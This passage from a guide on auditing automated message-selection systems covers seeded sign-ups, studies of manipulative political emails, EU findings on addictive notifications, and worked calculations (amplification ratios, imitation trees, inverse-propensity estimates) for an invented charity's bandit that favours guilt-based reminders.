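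The reward definition should include the period in which a response counts. If the charity cut that period from seven days to one, a supporter who responded after thinking it over for a weekend would no longer count as a success, and reminders with a deadline would gain an advantage without anyone changing the templates. An auditor who knows the date of the change can check whether false urgency became more common after it.

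Before relying on random traffic, the auditor should run a quick test that it really is random. If it is, each of the charity's templates will usually be within about 120 of the expected 4,170 random sends a month. If template 7 has only 3,600, something other than chance influenced the choice, perhaps an eligibility rule, and the auditor needs to find out what.

The records of unsubscribes have to include people who have since left. If a company's messages drive unhappy subscribers away, it will find few of them by studying only its current subscribers. Complaints may also be split between the sender and public officials, as they were in Michigan.

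Records that link each message to its recipients' responses can reveal a good deal about both the messages and the recipients. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) uses records of emails in which organisations asked people to take an action, such as contacting their legislators, and of whether each recipient did so. Organisations sent the same people different emails over time, so the researchers could distinguish an email that interested nobody from one that failed only with certain groups. The data cover only people who acted on between 5% and 95% of the emails they received. An auditor would also want data on people below 5%, since some of them may have stopped responding because of the messages.

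The researchers did not release those emails, for privacy reasons, and a company may well refuse an auditor on the same grounds. The auditor can instead work on the company's own computers, with codes in place of names. The auditor can also open a few ordinary accounts before the audit starts and compare the messages they receive with the log. If a message is in the inbox but not in the log, the log omits part of the system, such as mailings sent by an outside agency.

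### Reward Reports

Most of these records exist only if somebody decided in advance to keep them. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, propose a document that would record the main design decisions. They argue that the risks of ordinary machine learning lie mainly in a model's outputs, while those of reinforcement learning begin with how the designers specified the task, long before anyone can inspect the outputs.

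A Reward Report lists the types of feedback a system uses and the performance measures its designers considered. It also explains why they thought their choice of states, actions and rewards was appropriate. The report specifies when the designers must revise it, for example after an evaluation of the system's performance. It builds on model cards and datasheets, which are standard descriptions of trained models and datasets.

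In the invented charity's report, staff might write that they considered basing the reward on each supporter's total giving over a year, but chose donations per reminder because the results came in sooner. They might add that they left out unsubscribes because another department stored them, and that they would review the reward if unsubscribes rose by a fifth. An auditor could then check whether unsubscribes rose and whether the review took place.

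Gilbert and colleagues also apply the idea to "human-driven" reinforcement learning, in which people make some or all of the adjustments. This suits message systems because a marketing team that picks the winning subject line every week is doing by hand much of what a bandit algorithm does.

The proposal is a limited source of evidence because its main recommendation concerns safety-critical systems, which few people would take to include donation reminders. The company also writes the report, and even if the report is truthful, auditors still need to see the messages.

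### How much access is enough

With *black-box access*, an auditor can give a system inputs and see its outputs, but cannot look inside. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outputs alone make it hard to trace a fault to its cause or to examine the parts of a system separately, and that an auditor can easily miss behaviour that no test triggered. *White-box access* to a model's internal workings allows more thorough tests. *Outside-the-box access* covers information about how developers built and used the system, such as code, training data, documentation and internal test results. This information helps the auditor decide what to test.

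For a message policy, outside-the-box records are usually more useful than white-box access. White-box access to the charity's bandit would add only 24 learned numbers, two for each template.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It notes that auditors can use the same methods on any type of model, that the results reflect how the system behaves in practice, and that black-box access avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper leaves open when auditors need deeper access, so it conflicts with Casper and colleagues less than the titles might suggest.

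These advantages shrink when the system sends messages instead of answering questions. An auditor can ask a chatbot the same question a hundred times, but someone on a charity's mailing list cannot rerun the choice of Tuesday's reminder under the same conditions, because by Wednesday the bandit algorithm's counts and the recipient's history have changed. Outsiders also see only the messages sent to accounts they control, which is less than full black-box access.

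*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur and Acar, 2019) describes an automated search of about 53,000 product pages on 11,000 shopping websites. The search found 1,818 examples of *dark patterns*, interface designs that push or trick people into decisions they did not intend. The researchers then checked these examples for deception and found it on 183 of the websites. They needed no company's permission, and no single company's records could have shown how common the practices were across the industry.

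### Collecting messages from outside

The most direct method is the *seeded sign-up*, in which the auditor joins a mailing list under an invented identity and saves everything that arrives. A team at Virginia Tech began by using each identity only once, so that it could trace any later spam to a single sign-up. It used almost 300 identities in its first year. Virginia Tech's *Researchers investigate how political campaigns use and abuse email addresses* (2025) describes the team's current software, which generates realistic identities from census averages and records where each one has been used.

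The team signed up for presidential candidates' mailing lists and studied the messages from November 2023 to April 2025. Accounts that donated received about two and a half times as many emails as those that didn't, and more requests for money. An auditor whose fake supporters never donate would therefore see a much milder campaign than real donors. The volume is also a practical problem, since reading everything sent to one account would have taken 50 hours on average.

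A cheaper approach is to use many variations of one email address, as the news organisation The Markup (2020) did when it investigated how Gmail sorted political emails. It added a different label to its address for each organisation it signed up with, so it could trace each email to a sign-up. The Markup always gave a zip code in Tampa, Florida, when a form asked for one, so the emails it received may not be typical of those sent elsewhere. It also acknowledged that its list of advocacy groups was not a scientific sample. It had deliberately included groups that had already complained about falling open rates.

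*Data donation* collects messages that invented people would not get. Volunteers forward their emails, share screenshots of notifications or install software that collects them. In the European Union they can also ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, which may include the groups it has sorted them into and past messages. But volunteers are rarely typical. People who felt manipulated may be keener to take part, and those who deleted the messages in disgust will have nothing to share. The auditor must also protect other people's private information, such as the name of a friend in a notification.

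The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to run public libraries of the adverts they show. Each entry includes the advert's content, its advertiser, the dates it ran, the main targeting criteria and the number of people it reached. If one version of an advert reached far more people than another, the platform's software may have favoured it, or the advertiser may have spent more on it. The libraries do not cover emails or notifications.

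Since October 2025, the same law has let vetted researchers request unpublished data from very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to study risks such as harm to mental health. A researcher could in principle ask for notification texts and the results of tests on them. Like the ban on manipulative interfaces in Article 25, this right would not apply to the invented charity.

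### Automated accounts on TikTok

Some outside auditors program accounts to behave like users. In 2023 Amnesty International and two partner organisations did this on TikTok's "For You" feed, which chooses videos for each user. They set up more than 30 automated accounts that posed as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States, and had some of them show an interest in videos about sadness or mental health. After five to six hours, almost half the videos in those accounts' feeds were about mental health and potentially harmful, about ten times the level for accounts that had shown no such interest.

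The design's strength is its comparison with uninterested accounts, which separates the effect of the viewing behaviour from whatever TikTok was showing everyone that week. The result is still hard to apply to real teenagers. A program that seeks out every sad video behaves more consistently than a child would, and a new account gives the algorithm little other information to use. TikTok may also recognise automated accounts and treat them differently. The researchers had to judge which videos were potentially harmful, and other people might classify them differently.

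Amnesty supplemented the accounts with testimony from young people and bereaved parents, who described how the feed had worsened teenagers' struggles with depression and self-harm (Dittmer, 2026, *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*). This testimony suggests that the problem affects real users, though it cannot show how many.

To audit notifications this way, the account needs a phone, or software that imitates one, with notifications switched on. The auditor also has to leave the app unopened for days at a time, because many notifications are meant to bring back people who have stopped opening it.

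### More than 300,000 political emails

Mathur, Wang and colleagues used seeded sign-ups on a far larger scale for *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (2023). They collected emails from more than 3,000 campaigns and organisations during the 2020 US election cycle. After analysing the first 100,000, they reported that their collection was already about 100 times larger than any set of election emails in earlier academic work.

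They gathered the emails in several steps:

1. A program built on OpenWPM, a tool that automates a web browser for privacy research, filled in the sign-up forms on the senders' websites.
2. A mail server saved everything that arrived. The full dataset contains 317,366 emails.
3. The researchers collected emails from different places in the United States, so that they could compare what the same sender sent to each.
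4. They analysed the line that names the sender and the subject line for six tactics meant to get people to open an email.

The early analysis covered emails from 2 December 2019 to 25 June 2020. According to MediaPost's *Political Email Campaigns Use 'Devious' Fundraising Tactics, Princeton Study Finds*, the senders were roughly 2,440 candidates, 264 political action committees and 127 other organisations. Of the candidates, 1,084 were running for federal office and the rest for state office. The six tactics and the examples below come from The Cyber Post.

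| Tactic | What the sender does | Example | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ongoing thread | Makes the email look like part of a conversation the reader has joined | "John, me (2)" as the sender's name | Sender line |
| False reply or forward | Adds "Re:" or "Fwd:" to a new email | "Re:" before the subject | Subject line |
| Obscured name | Hides who sent the email until the reader opens it | A sender's name that identifies nobody | Sender line |
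| Withheld information | Leaves out what the email is about | "let's prove him wrong" | Subject line |
| Sensationalism | Uses shocking or exaggerated wording | "HUGE ANNOUNCEMENT" | Subject line |
| Urgency | Uses deadlines, countdowns or goals, some of them fake | "1 huge goal, 1 last chance to help reach it!" | Subject line |

The first three are dark patterns, which deceive readers through the layout of their inbox. The median active sender used them in 5% of its emails and the other three, which rely on curiosity and pressure, in 37%. In the early analysis, the typical sender had used at least one of the six in about 43% of its emails, and 99% of senders had used them at least occasionally.

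Dark patterns are easier to detect reliably than sensationalism. A false thread has a recognisable format, and an account that has never written to a campaign cannot receive a genuine reply from it. Sensationalism is more a matter of judgement, so two labellers could reasonably disagree. Urgency is difficult to assess because campaigns have real deadlines for reporting their finances, so a subject line such as "April Deadline" might be accurate.

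The 37% measures the use of six tactics that persuade someone to open an email, not exploitation as the codebook defines it. "HUGE ANNOUNCEMENT", for example, may irritate readers, but it doesn't threaten or blame them. The six tactics also leave out guilt and shame. The text inside the emails could be worse. Mathur and colleagues found misleading promises to match donations, and surveys that made it look as if people had to donate before they could submit their answers.

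In the early analysis, the sign-ups also showed that 200 senders had passed email addresses on to others, which someone reading only the emails could have missed. Of these senders, 114 had no privacy policy on their website, 14 had a policy that claimed they did not share personal information, and only 48 had a policy that disclosed the sharing.

### Where the tactics came from

The emails show that these tactics were widespread in 2020, but not how campaigns came to use them. Senders had an obvious motive, since people open only about a fifth of political emails, according to *How campaigns use manipulative tricks to convince you to open their emails* (Sullivan, 2020). A campaign might have found a tactic by testing, hired a copywriter who already used it, or copied it from a rival. The subject line would be the same in each case.

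Mathur and colleagues compared emails from different places and found evidence that senders refined these tactics through *A/B tests*, in which a sender gives different groups different versions and compares the results. But someone had to write those versions before they could be tested. An outsider can see that a campaign tried two subject lines, but not how many people opened each or whether the campaign would have used the more manipulative one anyway.

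In British politics, staff have described all three influences at once. A former adviser at the Conservative Party's headquarters told the magazine Prospect that colleagues wrote four or five subject lines, tested them on part of the mailing list, and an hour later used the one with the highest open rate for everyone else. The staff bet on which would win. Prospect's *Why I'm getting saucy messages* also describes an "arms race" in which the parties made their emails ever more eye-catching. A test may therefore have picked each subject line, but from options that staff had written with rival parties' emails in mind.

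Some senders may buy a tactic. Mathur and Acar found 22 outside companies that offered shopping websites ready-made dark patterns. A shop that installed such a product could end up showing customers false urgency messages it had neither written nor tested.

Mummalaneni, Wang and Isaac (2024) analysed 764 emails from 19 candidates in the 2020 Democratic presidential primary to estimate how features such as empathy and vulnerability affected donations, accounting for differences between the candidates and between their recipients. Evidence that a feature raises money would show that campaigns had a reason to use it, but would not prove that any of them adopted it for that reason. To establish why a campaign adopted a feature, an auditor would need its drafts, its test results and the dates on which it changed its emails.

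### What regulators have found about notifications

Regulators can demand internal records that researchers usually lack. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act, and named push notifications, autoplay and endless scrolling among the features responsible. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), investigators used TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, and its answers to repeated requests for information. They also reviewed scientific research and interviewed experts on behavioural addiction.

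One of the Commission's criticisms is that, when assessing risks, TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. A response-rate objective would count many of those visits as successes. TikTok rejects the findings, which a spokesperson called "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

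In July the European Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook, and its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) again names push notifications. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that this decision has a contestable legal basis and makes more sense as a strategic and symbolic move. Both cases treat notifications as one part of a design that keeps people in the app, so they offer little guidance on which wordings are acceptable.

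On 6 November, the Commission preliminarily found TikTok's "For You" feed in breach as well. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time when it recommends videos and to give more weight to preferences that users state explicitly. This would, in effect, change what the algorithm optimises. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of the company's annual revenue.

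An Italian case deals more directly with the wording of individual messages. In January 2026 the Italian Competition Authority opened two investigations into the games company Activision Blizzard over *Diablo Immortal* and *Call of Duty: Mobile*. Engadget's *Italian regulators are investigating Activision Blizzard's monetization practices* describes prompts and push notifications that may urge players not to miss out on rewards, or to buy a limited-time item before it disappears. These are allegations at the start of an investigation. The company's sales records should show whether the time limits were real.

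## Inspecting what the policy has learned to send

Once the auditor has labelled the messages and obtained the logs, the next job is to compare what the software learned to send with what it would have sent by chance. This works for systems that select templates or assemble messages from parts, because people can list and label all the options. The work goes in this order:

1. Label every option by tactic, including those the software hardly ever sends.
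2. Calculate how much more often each tactic goes out than it would by chance.
3. Read the scores the software has learned, and check them against random traffic.
4. Fit a small decision tree to the log to see which recipients get which tactic.
5. Estimate how many responses the organisation would lose by dropping a tactic.

None of these steps will reveal a tactic that the codebook leaves out.

### The amplification ratio

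The *amplification ratio* is a tactic's share of the messages sent, divided by its share under random choice from the same options. A ratio of 1 means the policy sends the tactic as often as random choice would, and a ratio below 1 means it sends the tactic less often. At the invented charity, guilt templates make up 25% of the library but 61% of last month's reminders, so their ratio is 61/25 = 2.44.

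| Templates | Share of sends | Share under random choice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (guilt) | 41% | 8.3% | 4.9 |
| 4 (guilt) | 12% | 8.3% | 1.4 |
| 11 (guilt) | 8% | 8.3% | 1.0 |
| All three guilt templates | 61% | 25% | 2.44 |
| The other nine | 39% | 75% | 0.52 |

The log covers all 1,000,000 reminders, so sampling error hardly matters, but the ratio depends heavily on how templates are labelled. If the labellers had decided template 7 did not use guilt, the remaining two guilt templates would make up 20% of sends and 16.7% of the library, and the ratio would fall to 1.2. The auditor should report the ratio for each template as well as for each tactic, and calculate a tactic's ratio with and without any template whose label is disputed.

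The table also doesn't show which features of a template lead the software to send it more often. Template 7 may do well because it appeals to guilt, or because it is short and has a good photograph. The ratio shows only that supporters receive far more messages that appeal to guilt than they would if templates were chosen at random.

The share of guilt templates expected under random choice depends on which templates each supporter is eligible to receive. Suppose the charity sent template 11 only to supporters who have stopped giving, and that this group received 20% of all reminders. Three of the 12 templates available for them would use guilt (25%), compared with two of 11 for everyone else (18.2%). The share under random choice would then be 0.20 × 25% + 0.80 × 18.2% = 19.5%, and the ratio would be 3.1. An auditor who ignored the rule and divided by 25% would understate how much more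 often the software picks guilt templates than random choice would.

### A library that staff have already optimised

Duolingo's practice reminders raise this problem and others. The company used to choose reminder templates at random. In a 2020 blog post, it explained how its engineers had replaced random selection with a bandit algorithm whose reward is a completed lesson. They call it a *sleeping, recovering bandit*, after two changes to the usual design.

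A template "sleeps" when it does not suit the learner. Some reminders make sense only on a Monday, or only for people who have placed an in-app wager on keeping up their *streak*, an unbroken run of days of practice. Raw response rates would overstate how well templates written for keen learners work, because many of those learners practise no matter which reminder they get. Suppose learners with long streaks practise after 60% of streak reminders and 62% of other reminders, while the average for all learners is 20%. The streak template would look three times as good as the average, although it does slightly worse than the alternatives with the same learners. Duolingo avoids this error by comparing each template only with others sent to the same type of learner.

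A template "recovers" in the sense that it loses part of its score when a learner has just seen it and regains it over time. The company had found that unfamiliar reminders work better than familiar ones, so it spaces out repeats using the forgetting curve from its model of how people learn words. This penalty limits how often a template can go to the same person, so a template with a high score can still have a modest amplification ratio. The penalty limits a tactic much less, because software with three guilt templates can rotate them and send guilt every day while leaving two days between uses of each template. This is a good reason for auditors to calculate the ratio by tactic.

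In Duolingo's test against random choice, the bandit raised the number of daily users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by more than 2%, according to *Duo, the Push, and the Bandits*, a newsletter by vicki, a machine-learning engineer. These gains came on top of those from years of A/B tests on the templates. Duolingo tries each new template on a small number of learners and keeps only the best.

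Random choice from such a library is a poor estimate of what staff would send without optimisation. Suppose the charity's staff had drafted 40 reminders, four of which used guilt, and kept the 12 that raised the most money in tests, including three of the guilt ones. Testing would have raised the share of reminders using guilt from 10% to 25%, and the bandit then raised it to 61%. Guilt would now be 6.1 times as common as in the original drafts, but an auditor who looked only at the bandit would report 2.44 times, so it is worth asking for the rejected drafts.

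Little of the wording Duolingo has published suggests that its bandit favours guilt. Its blog post gives the example "Time for [language]", which works very well for people learning Chinese but is usually not the best choice for people learning English. The post does include a joke that readers who swipe a reminder away have "probably felt a bit guilty". vicki describes one frequent reminder that caused guilt every time, but also argues that the reminders help learners, who soon forget a language without practice.

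The best-documented case of emotional pressure may come from a fixed rule rather than the bandit. In *How to Make Learning as Addictive as Social Media*, a 2023 talk, Duolingo's chief executive Luis von Ahn says that when somebody has not used the app for seven days, the company stops its reminders and sends a last one: "These reminders don't seem to be working. We'll stop sending them for now." He calls the message passive-aggressive and says people come back because they feel that the app's owl mascot has given up on them. Nothing in the talk indicates that a bandit picks this message, so an auditor who labelled only the bandit's templates could miss it. The audit should therefore also cover messages sent by fixed rules.

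Duolingo has released data on 200 million reminders, showing which template each person received and whether they responded within two hours. The old system chose templates at random, so an auditor who knows which ones were eligible can work out the probability that each was sent, known as its propensity. If eight templates were eligible, each had a one in eight chance. The auditor would also need the templates' wording to label the tactics.

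### Reading the learned scores

The charity's bandit keeps an estimated response rate for each template. These rates can look reassuringly similar when the bandit is sending one template much more often than the others, because with enough data Thompson sampling will usually choose the best template even if it is only slightly better than the rest.

The auditor should check the scores against random traffic, where the software's preferences could not affect who got what. Of the 50,000 reminders the charity sent at random last month, 12,500 used guilt and brought in 575 donations, or 4.6%. The other 37,500 brought in 1,500, or 4.0%. The gap is 0.6 percentage points, and its standard error is

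√(0.046 × 0.954 / 12,500 + 0.040 × 0.960 / 37,500) ≈ 0.0021, or 0.21 points.

The 95% confidence interval is 0.6 ± 1.96 × 0.21, or about 0.2 to 1.0 points. Guilt-based reminders probably bring in more donations, but only about 15% more per reminder. For that small advantage, supporters receive 2.44 times as much guilt as they would by chance.

When a system assembles messages from parts, an auditor can look for the effect of each part. Gaul, Keusch and colleagues (2025), in *Invitation Messages for Business Surveys*, used a bandit to choose emails that invited German firms to take part in a voluntary survey. They wrote two versions of each of five elements, which made 32 messages. For the first four weeks they sent all 32 equally often. For the next 11 weeks they used Thompson sampling, updated weekly, but still sent every message at least four times each working day. Over the whole period,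 7,833 of the 176,000 firms that opened the email started the survey.

| Element | What the changed version did | Effect on the share starting the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | Named the recipient's business | +0.41 points |
| Plea | Asked for help instead of inviting an opinion | +0.25 points |
| Authority | Added the senders' titles and universities | +0.16 points |
| Data protection | Stressed privacy in a separate block of text | −0.18 points |
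| Link position | Put the survey link near the top | No clear effect |

The rates for whole messages ranged from 3.4% to 4.9%. The best message named the business, included the titles, pleaded for help, put the link near the top and did not stress privacy. The worst did the opposite on all five. Gaul and colleagues estimate that the bandit brought in about 7% more survey starts after the fourth week than sending each message equally often would have.

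An auditor could calculate an amplification ratio for the plea, since half of the 32 messages contained one. "Please help by participating!" blames nobody, so it would not count as guilt under the codebook. The result for data protection may matter more. Stressing privacy lowered the response, so the bandit would tend to send fewer of the messages that did so, although some recipients might have wanted to read about it. Useful information is therefore worth labelling as well as tactics, so that an auditor can check whether its ratio has fallen below 1.

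The survey also shows how much data it takes to detect such small effects. In the first four weeks, about 24,000 firms opened a message with the plea and 24,000 opened one without it. With start rates near 4.2%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.36 points, too wide to detect an effect of 0.25 points. The later weeks add data, but a bandit collected them. If a message does badly at first by chance, the bandit sends it less often, so there is less new data to correct the low estimate. Ordinary confidence intervals can also be wrong when two messages are almost equally good. Gaul and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a method that treats each batch of emails separately, since the odds of sending each message stay fixed within a batch, and then combines the results. Their main findings held.

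A learned weight can be harder to interpret than an experimental effect. The REINFORCE trial tested text messages that reminded people with type 2 diabetes to take their medicine. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports on 60 patients, 29 of whom received daily texts for six months. Electronic pill bottles recorded whether they took their medicine, and the reinforcement learning algorithm used this as its reward.

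The researchers built the texts from five components:

- framing, which could be neutral, stress the benefits of taking the medicine or warn of the consequences of not taking it
- the number of days in the past week on which the patient had taken it
- a mention of loved ones
- either a reminder or some information
- a question for the patient to reflect on

A contextual bandit chose the components for each patient, and the system then picked at random from the matching texts, drawn from a set of 128 covering 47 combinations. This design lets an auditor follow each component over time without labelling thousands of messages. Warnings were common at first and became rarer, while positive framing was rare in the first two months and became more common. So an optimiser does not always move towards fear, though the reward here was a healthy habit measured every day for six months, which is very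 different from a click. An average over the whole trial would have hidden this change, which is a reason to calculate the amplification ratio for each week.

The model's weights are less informative because they measure how strongly each component affected the model's predictions, but not whether it raised or lowered them. Positive framing, the weekly record and the mention of loved ones had the largest weights of the five components. To find the direction of each effect, an auditor would have to run the model on the same patient's data with and without the component and compare the predictions.

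Simple averages can mislead as well. Patients took 81% of their doses on days when they received a warning and 76% on days with a positive message, yet the algorithm was moving away from warnings. The averages ignore which patients received which texts, and with only 29 patients, a few very reliable ones could explain the difference. Lauffenburger and colleagues treat their analyses of individual components as exploratory. The trial's main result was that adjusted adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher than in the control group (interval 1.7 to 27.1). Since the control group received no such texts, the trial cannot separate the benefit of learned selection from the benefit of getting daily texts at all.

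The researchers' labels also can't replace the auditor's codebook. A mention of loved ones can encourage or pressure a patient, depending on the sentence. A warning about skipping diabetes medicine is fair if it is true and proportionate.

### Imitating the policy with a small tree

A policy that takes account of the recipient may use dozens of facts at once, and nobody can read its rule directly. An auditor can approximate it with a *decision tree*, which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree that researchers learned from the Michigan letters was itself a rule for choosing letters. An *imitation tree* is only a readable summary of another policy's choices. The auditor makes one as follows:

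1. Take the messages that the learned policy chose, leaving out random traffic. Give each one a row in a table, with the facts the software had about the recipient at the time.
2. Add a column for the probability that the policy would send this person a guilt message. If the log does not contain it, record whether the message used guilt.
3. Fit a tree with at most three levels of questions to half of the rows.
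4. Use the other half to check that each group really received the share of guilt that the tree predicts.
5. Calculate the amplification ratio for each group.

The tree should find no useful split in the charity's data, because the bandit uses no facts about supporters. If the tree does split supporters by whether they have stopped giving, the cause might be an eligibility rule or the timing of the reminders. For example, if the charity writes to former donors at the end of the month, they will receive whichever message the bandit favours by then.

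For a tree with something to find, suppose the charity replaces its bandit with a contextual one, and guilt still makes up 61% of what it sends. The tree might look like this:

| Gave in the past year? | Ever donated after template 7? | Share of sends | Guilt messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not asked | 50% | 36% | 1.4 |
| No | No | 30% | 82% | 3.3 |
| No | Yes | 20% | 92% | 3.7 |

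Former donors now receive guilt-based messages more than twice as often as current donors, and those who responded to them before receive the most. The overall ratio would still be 2.44, so it would not reveal either pattern.

Someone using this tree to guess whether each message used guilt would be right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for guessing "guilt" every time. The policy chooses partly at random, so even a perfect description of it would produce many wrong guesses. The comparison in step 4 is a fairer test.

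A tree can pass this test and still mislead. When two facts are correlated, the tree tends to use only one. If older supporters are also more likely to have stopped giving, the tree might use only past gifts even though the policy responds to age. The auditor can remove past gifts, fit the tree again and see whether age takes their place. If it does, the data cannot distinguish the two explanations, and only changing one fact at a time could settle which is right. The tree may also mislead because the software uses a fact that the auditor never received.

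Small groups can disappear from the tree. Suppose 1% of supporters have told the charity about a recent death in the family, and the policy sends them guilt-based messages 95% of the time. A tree that allows no group smaller than 5% of sends cannot show them separately, and its overall fit will be barely worse for it. The auditor should list the groups that matter beforehand and calculate their ratios directly, whether or not the tree splits on them.

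Small trees can also be unstable, because a slight difference in the data may change the first question and everything below it. Fitting the tree to several random halves of the log shows which questions recur.

The bandit in the business survey ignored recipients' characteristics, but firms with up to four employees were particularly receptive to the plea and to the senders' titles, while larger firms responded more to seeing their own name. A contextual bandit with access to staff numbers could have learned to send pleas mainly to the smallest firms, and an imitation tree might have revealed that pattern. Gaul and colleagues mention such tailoring as a way to raise responses further, but warn that it could make the survey's results less representative.

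### What a ban on guilt would cost

Managers who hear that 61% of their reminders use guilt will ask how much money they would lose by stopping. The auditor can estimate this without running a new experiment by using the *inverse-propensity estimator*. It uses the log of the old policy to predict how a new one would have done:

estimated response rate = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ × π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ

The log contains n messages. For message i, rᵢ is 1 if the recipient responded and 0 if not, aᵢ is the message, and xᵢ is the information the software had about the recipient. The old policy chose the message with probability pᵢ (its propensity), and the new policy would have chosen it with probability π(aᵢ | xᵢ). If the new policy would send a message four times as often as the old one did, each response to it counts four times, while a response to a message the new policy would never send has zero weight.

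The simplest ban for the charity is to have the software draw again whenever it picks a guilt template, until it gets another kind. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose every reminder had a 61% chance of being a guilt message.

1. The charity sent 610,000 guilt reminders, which brought in 4.6%, or 28,060 donations. The other 390,000 brought in 4.0%, or 15,600. The total is 43,660 donations, or about 4.37%.
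2. Under the ban, guilt reminders have a probability of zero, so their 28,060 donations drop out.
3. Every other template becomes 1/0.39 = 2.56 times as likely as before, so each of the 15,600 remaining donations counts as 2.56.
4. The estimate is 15,600 × 2.56 = 40,000 donations, or 4.0%.

The ban would reduce donations by about 3,660 a month, or 8% of the total. The 95% interval around the estimate of 4.0% is about ±0.06 percentage points. It would be ±0.2 points if the estimator used only the 37,500 randomly chosen reminders without guilt. The interval is narrower because the estimator also uses reminders that the learned policy chose.

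The calculation assumes that guilt has a similar effect on everyone. If the contextual version sends guilt mainly to the people it works best on, the ban will lower the response rate by more than 0.37 points. The estimator can account for this as long as each propensity reflects the information the policy had about that person. When a message without guilt is sent to a former donor who had an 8% chance of getting one, it then gets a weight of 12.5, while one sent to a current donor who had a 64% chance gets a weight of about 1.6.

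The loss could also turn out smaller. The estimate describes the old policy with guilt removed, but the bandit would keep learning, and the best of the nine remaining templates may do better than their average of 4.0%. The figure of 3,660 donations also doesn't include any future gifts from supporters who would otherwise have unsubscribed.

### When propensities are missing or close to zero

Without propensities, an auditor can rely on the response rate of messages that did not use guilt only if every recipient had the same chance of getting one of those messages, as in the simplified charity. This method fails when the policy chose messages according to the recipient. Suppose the charity had sent its thank-you notes mostly to loyal donors, who give 6% of the time whatever they receive. The average response rate for messages without guilt would then look high, and the ban might appear to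 raise donations. Duolingo's engineers faced the same problem with learners who had long streaks.

The auditor can try to reconstruct the propensities by rerunning an old version of the policy, or by estimating them from how often similar people received each message. The second method works only if the auditor knows every fact that influenced the choice of message. If a fundraiser removed some supporters from the guilt list by hand and kept no record, the estimated propensities will be wrong, and the auditor won't be able to tell from the log. Using only random traffic is safer in that case, although the interval will be wider.

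A different problem is that very small propensities make estimates imprecise. Suppose managers want to know what would happen if everyone received template 2, the thank-you note, and the learned policy has almost stopped choosing it. Its propensity is then little more than the 0.05 × 1/12 = 0.0042 from the random draw, so each donation that follows it counts about 240 times. Although the log contains a million reminders, the estimate is about as uncertain as one based on the 4,170 random sends of that template, with a margin of about 0.6 points either way.

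Without the random draw, the propensity might have been one in 100,000, and a single donation could change the result. An auditor can cap the weights, for example at 100, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it by undercounting the rarest messages. Preventing the problem is better, and Gaul and colleagues did so by sending every version at least four times a day.

If the propensity is exactly zero, no formula can correct the estimate. Suppose an old rule sends former donors, who get 20% of the charity's reminders, only guilt templates. The log then contains no evidence of how they would respond to anything else, and the estimator in effect counts their donations under a ban as zero, without any warning. If everyone else donates in response to 4.0% of reminders without guilt, the estimated response rate under a ban would be 0.80 × 4.0% = 3.2%, and the ban would appear to lower the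 response rate about three times as much as it did before. The auditor should count the recipients who had no chance of getting another kind of message, report them separately, and ask the charity to send some of them a different template at random.

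## Grouping messages to find tactics nobody has named

The checks so far all depend on the codebook, which covers only the tactics somebody thought of. Suppose the invented charity replaces its 12 templates with a language model that writes thousands of reminders for appeals about schools, wells and clinics. The charity tests several drafts of each reminder on small random groups of supporters, then sends everyone else the draft that brings in the most donations. Some drafts now contain the line "I told Maria you would help." The line contains no blame, deadline or threat, and it may be true. Labellers could check it against all six definitions and pass it as harmless, although readers who refuse will feel they are breaking a promise someone else made for them.

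An auditor can find lines like this by having software sort the messages into groups and then reading the groups. But messages resemble each other in many ways, most of them unrelated to tactics.

### What a word list finds and misses

A word list is the simplest way to search a large set of messages. The best-known test of this method used headlines from Upworthy, a media website famous for clickbait. Upworthy ran experiments that showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story. The Upworthy Research Archive holds these experiments from early 2013 to April 2015, including how many people saw each headline and how many clicked. It has no data on individual visitors, so researchers cannot use it to tell who responded to which headline.

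*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) counted positive and negative words in 53,699 headlines from 12,448 of the tests. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so at the average click rate of 1.39%, one negative word adds about 0.03 percentage points. Upworthy presented itself as a source of positive news, so an auditor going by its stated aims would have expected the opposite.

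Words linked to sadness raised the click rate, and words linked to joy or fear lowered it. Robertson and colleagues had expected words linked to fear and anger to raise it, but the result for anger was inconclusive. The fear result doesn't show that frightening headlines get fewer clicks, because a headline can frighten people without using any word on the list.

Word lists also misclassify words. In one headline, the list counted "Kind" in "Kind of Important" as positive. Two headlines for another story each contained one negative word, but the one with "crushed" had a click rate of 1.10% and the one with "troubling" had a rate of 0.66%. Upworthy also randomised whole headlines rather than individual words. A headline with a negative word usually differs from its rivals in other ways too, and those differences may explain some of the effect. A list of negative words would miss "I told Maria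 you would help", which contains none.

### Why clustering tends to find subjects

*Clustering* sorts texts into groups without a list of categories set in advance. First, a language model turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A common clustering method, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its texts' embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

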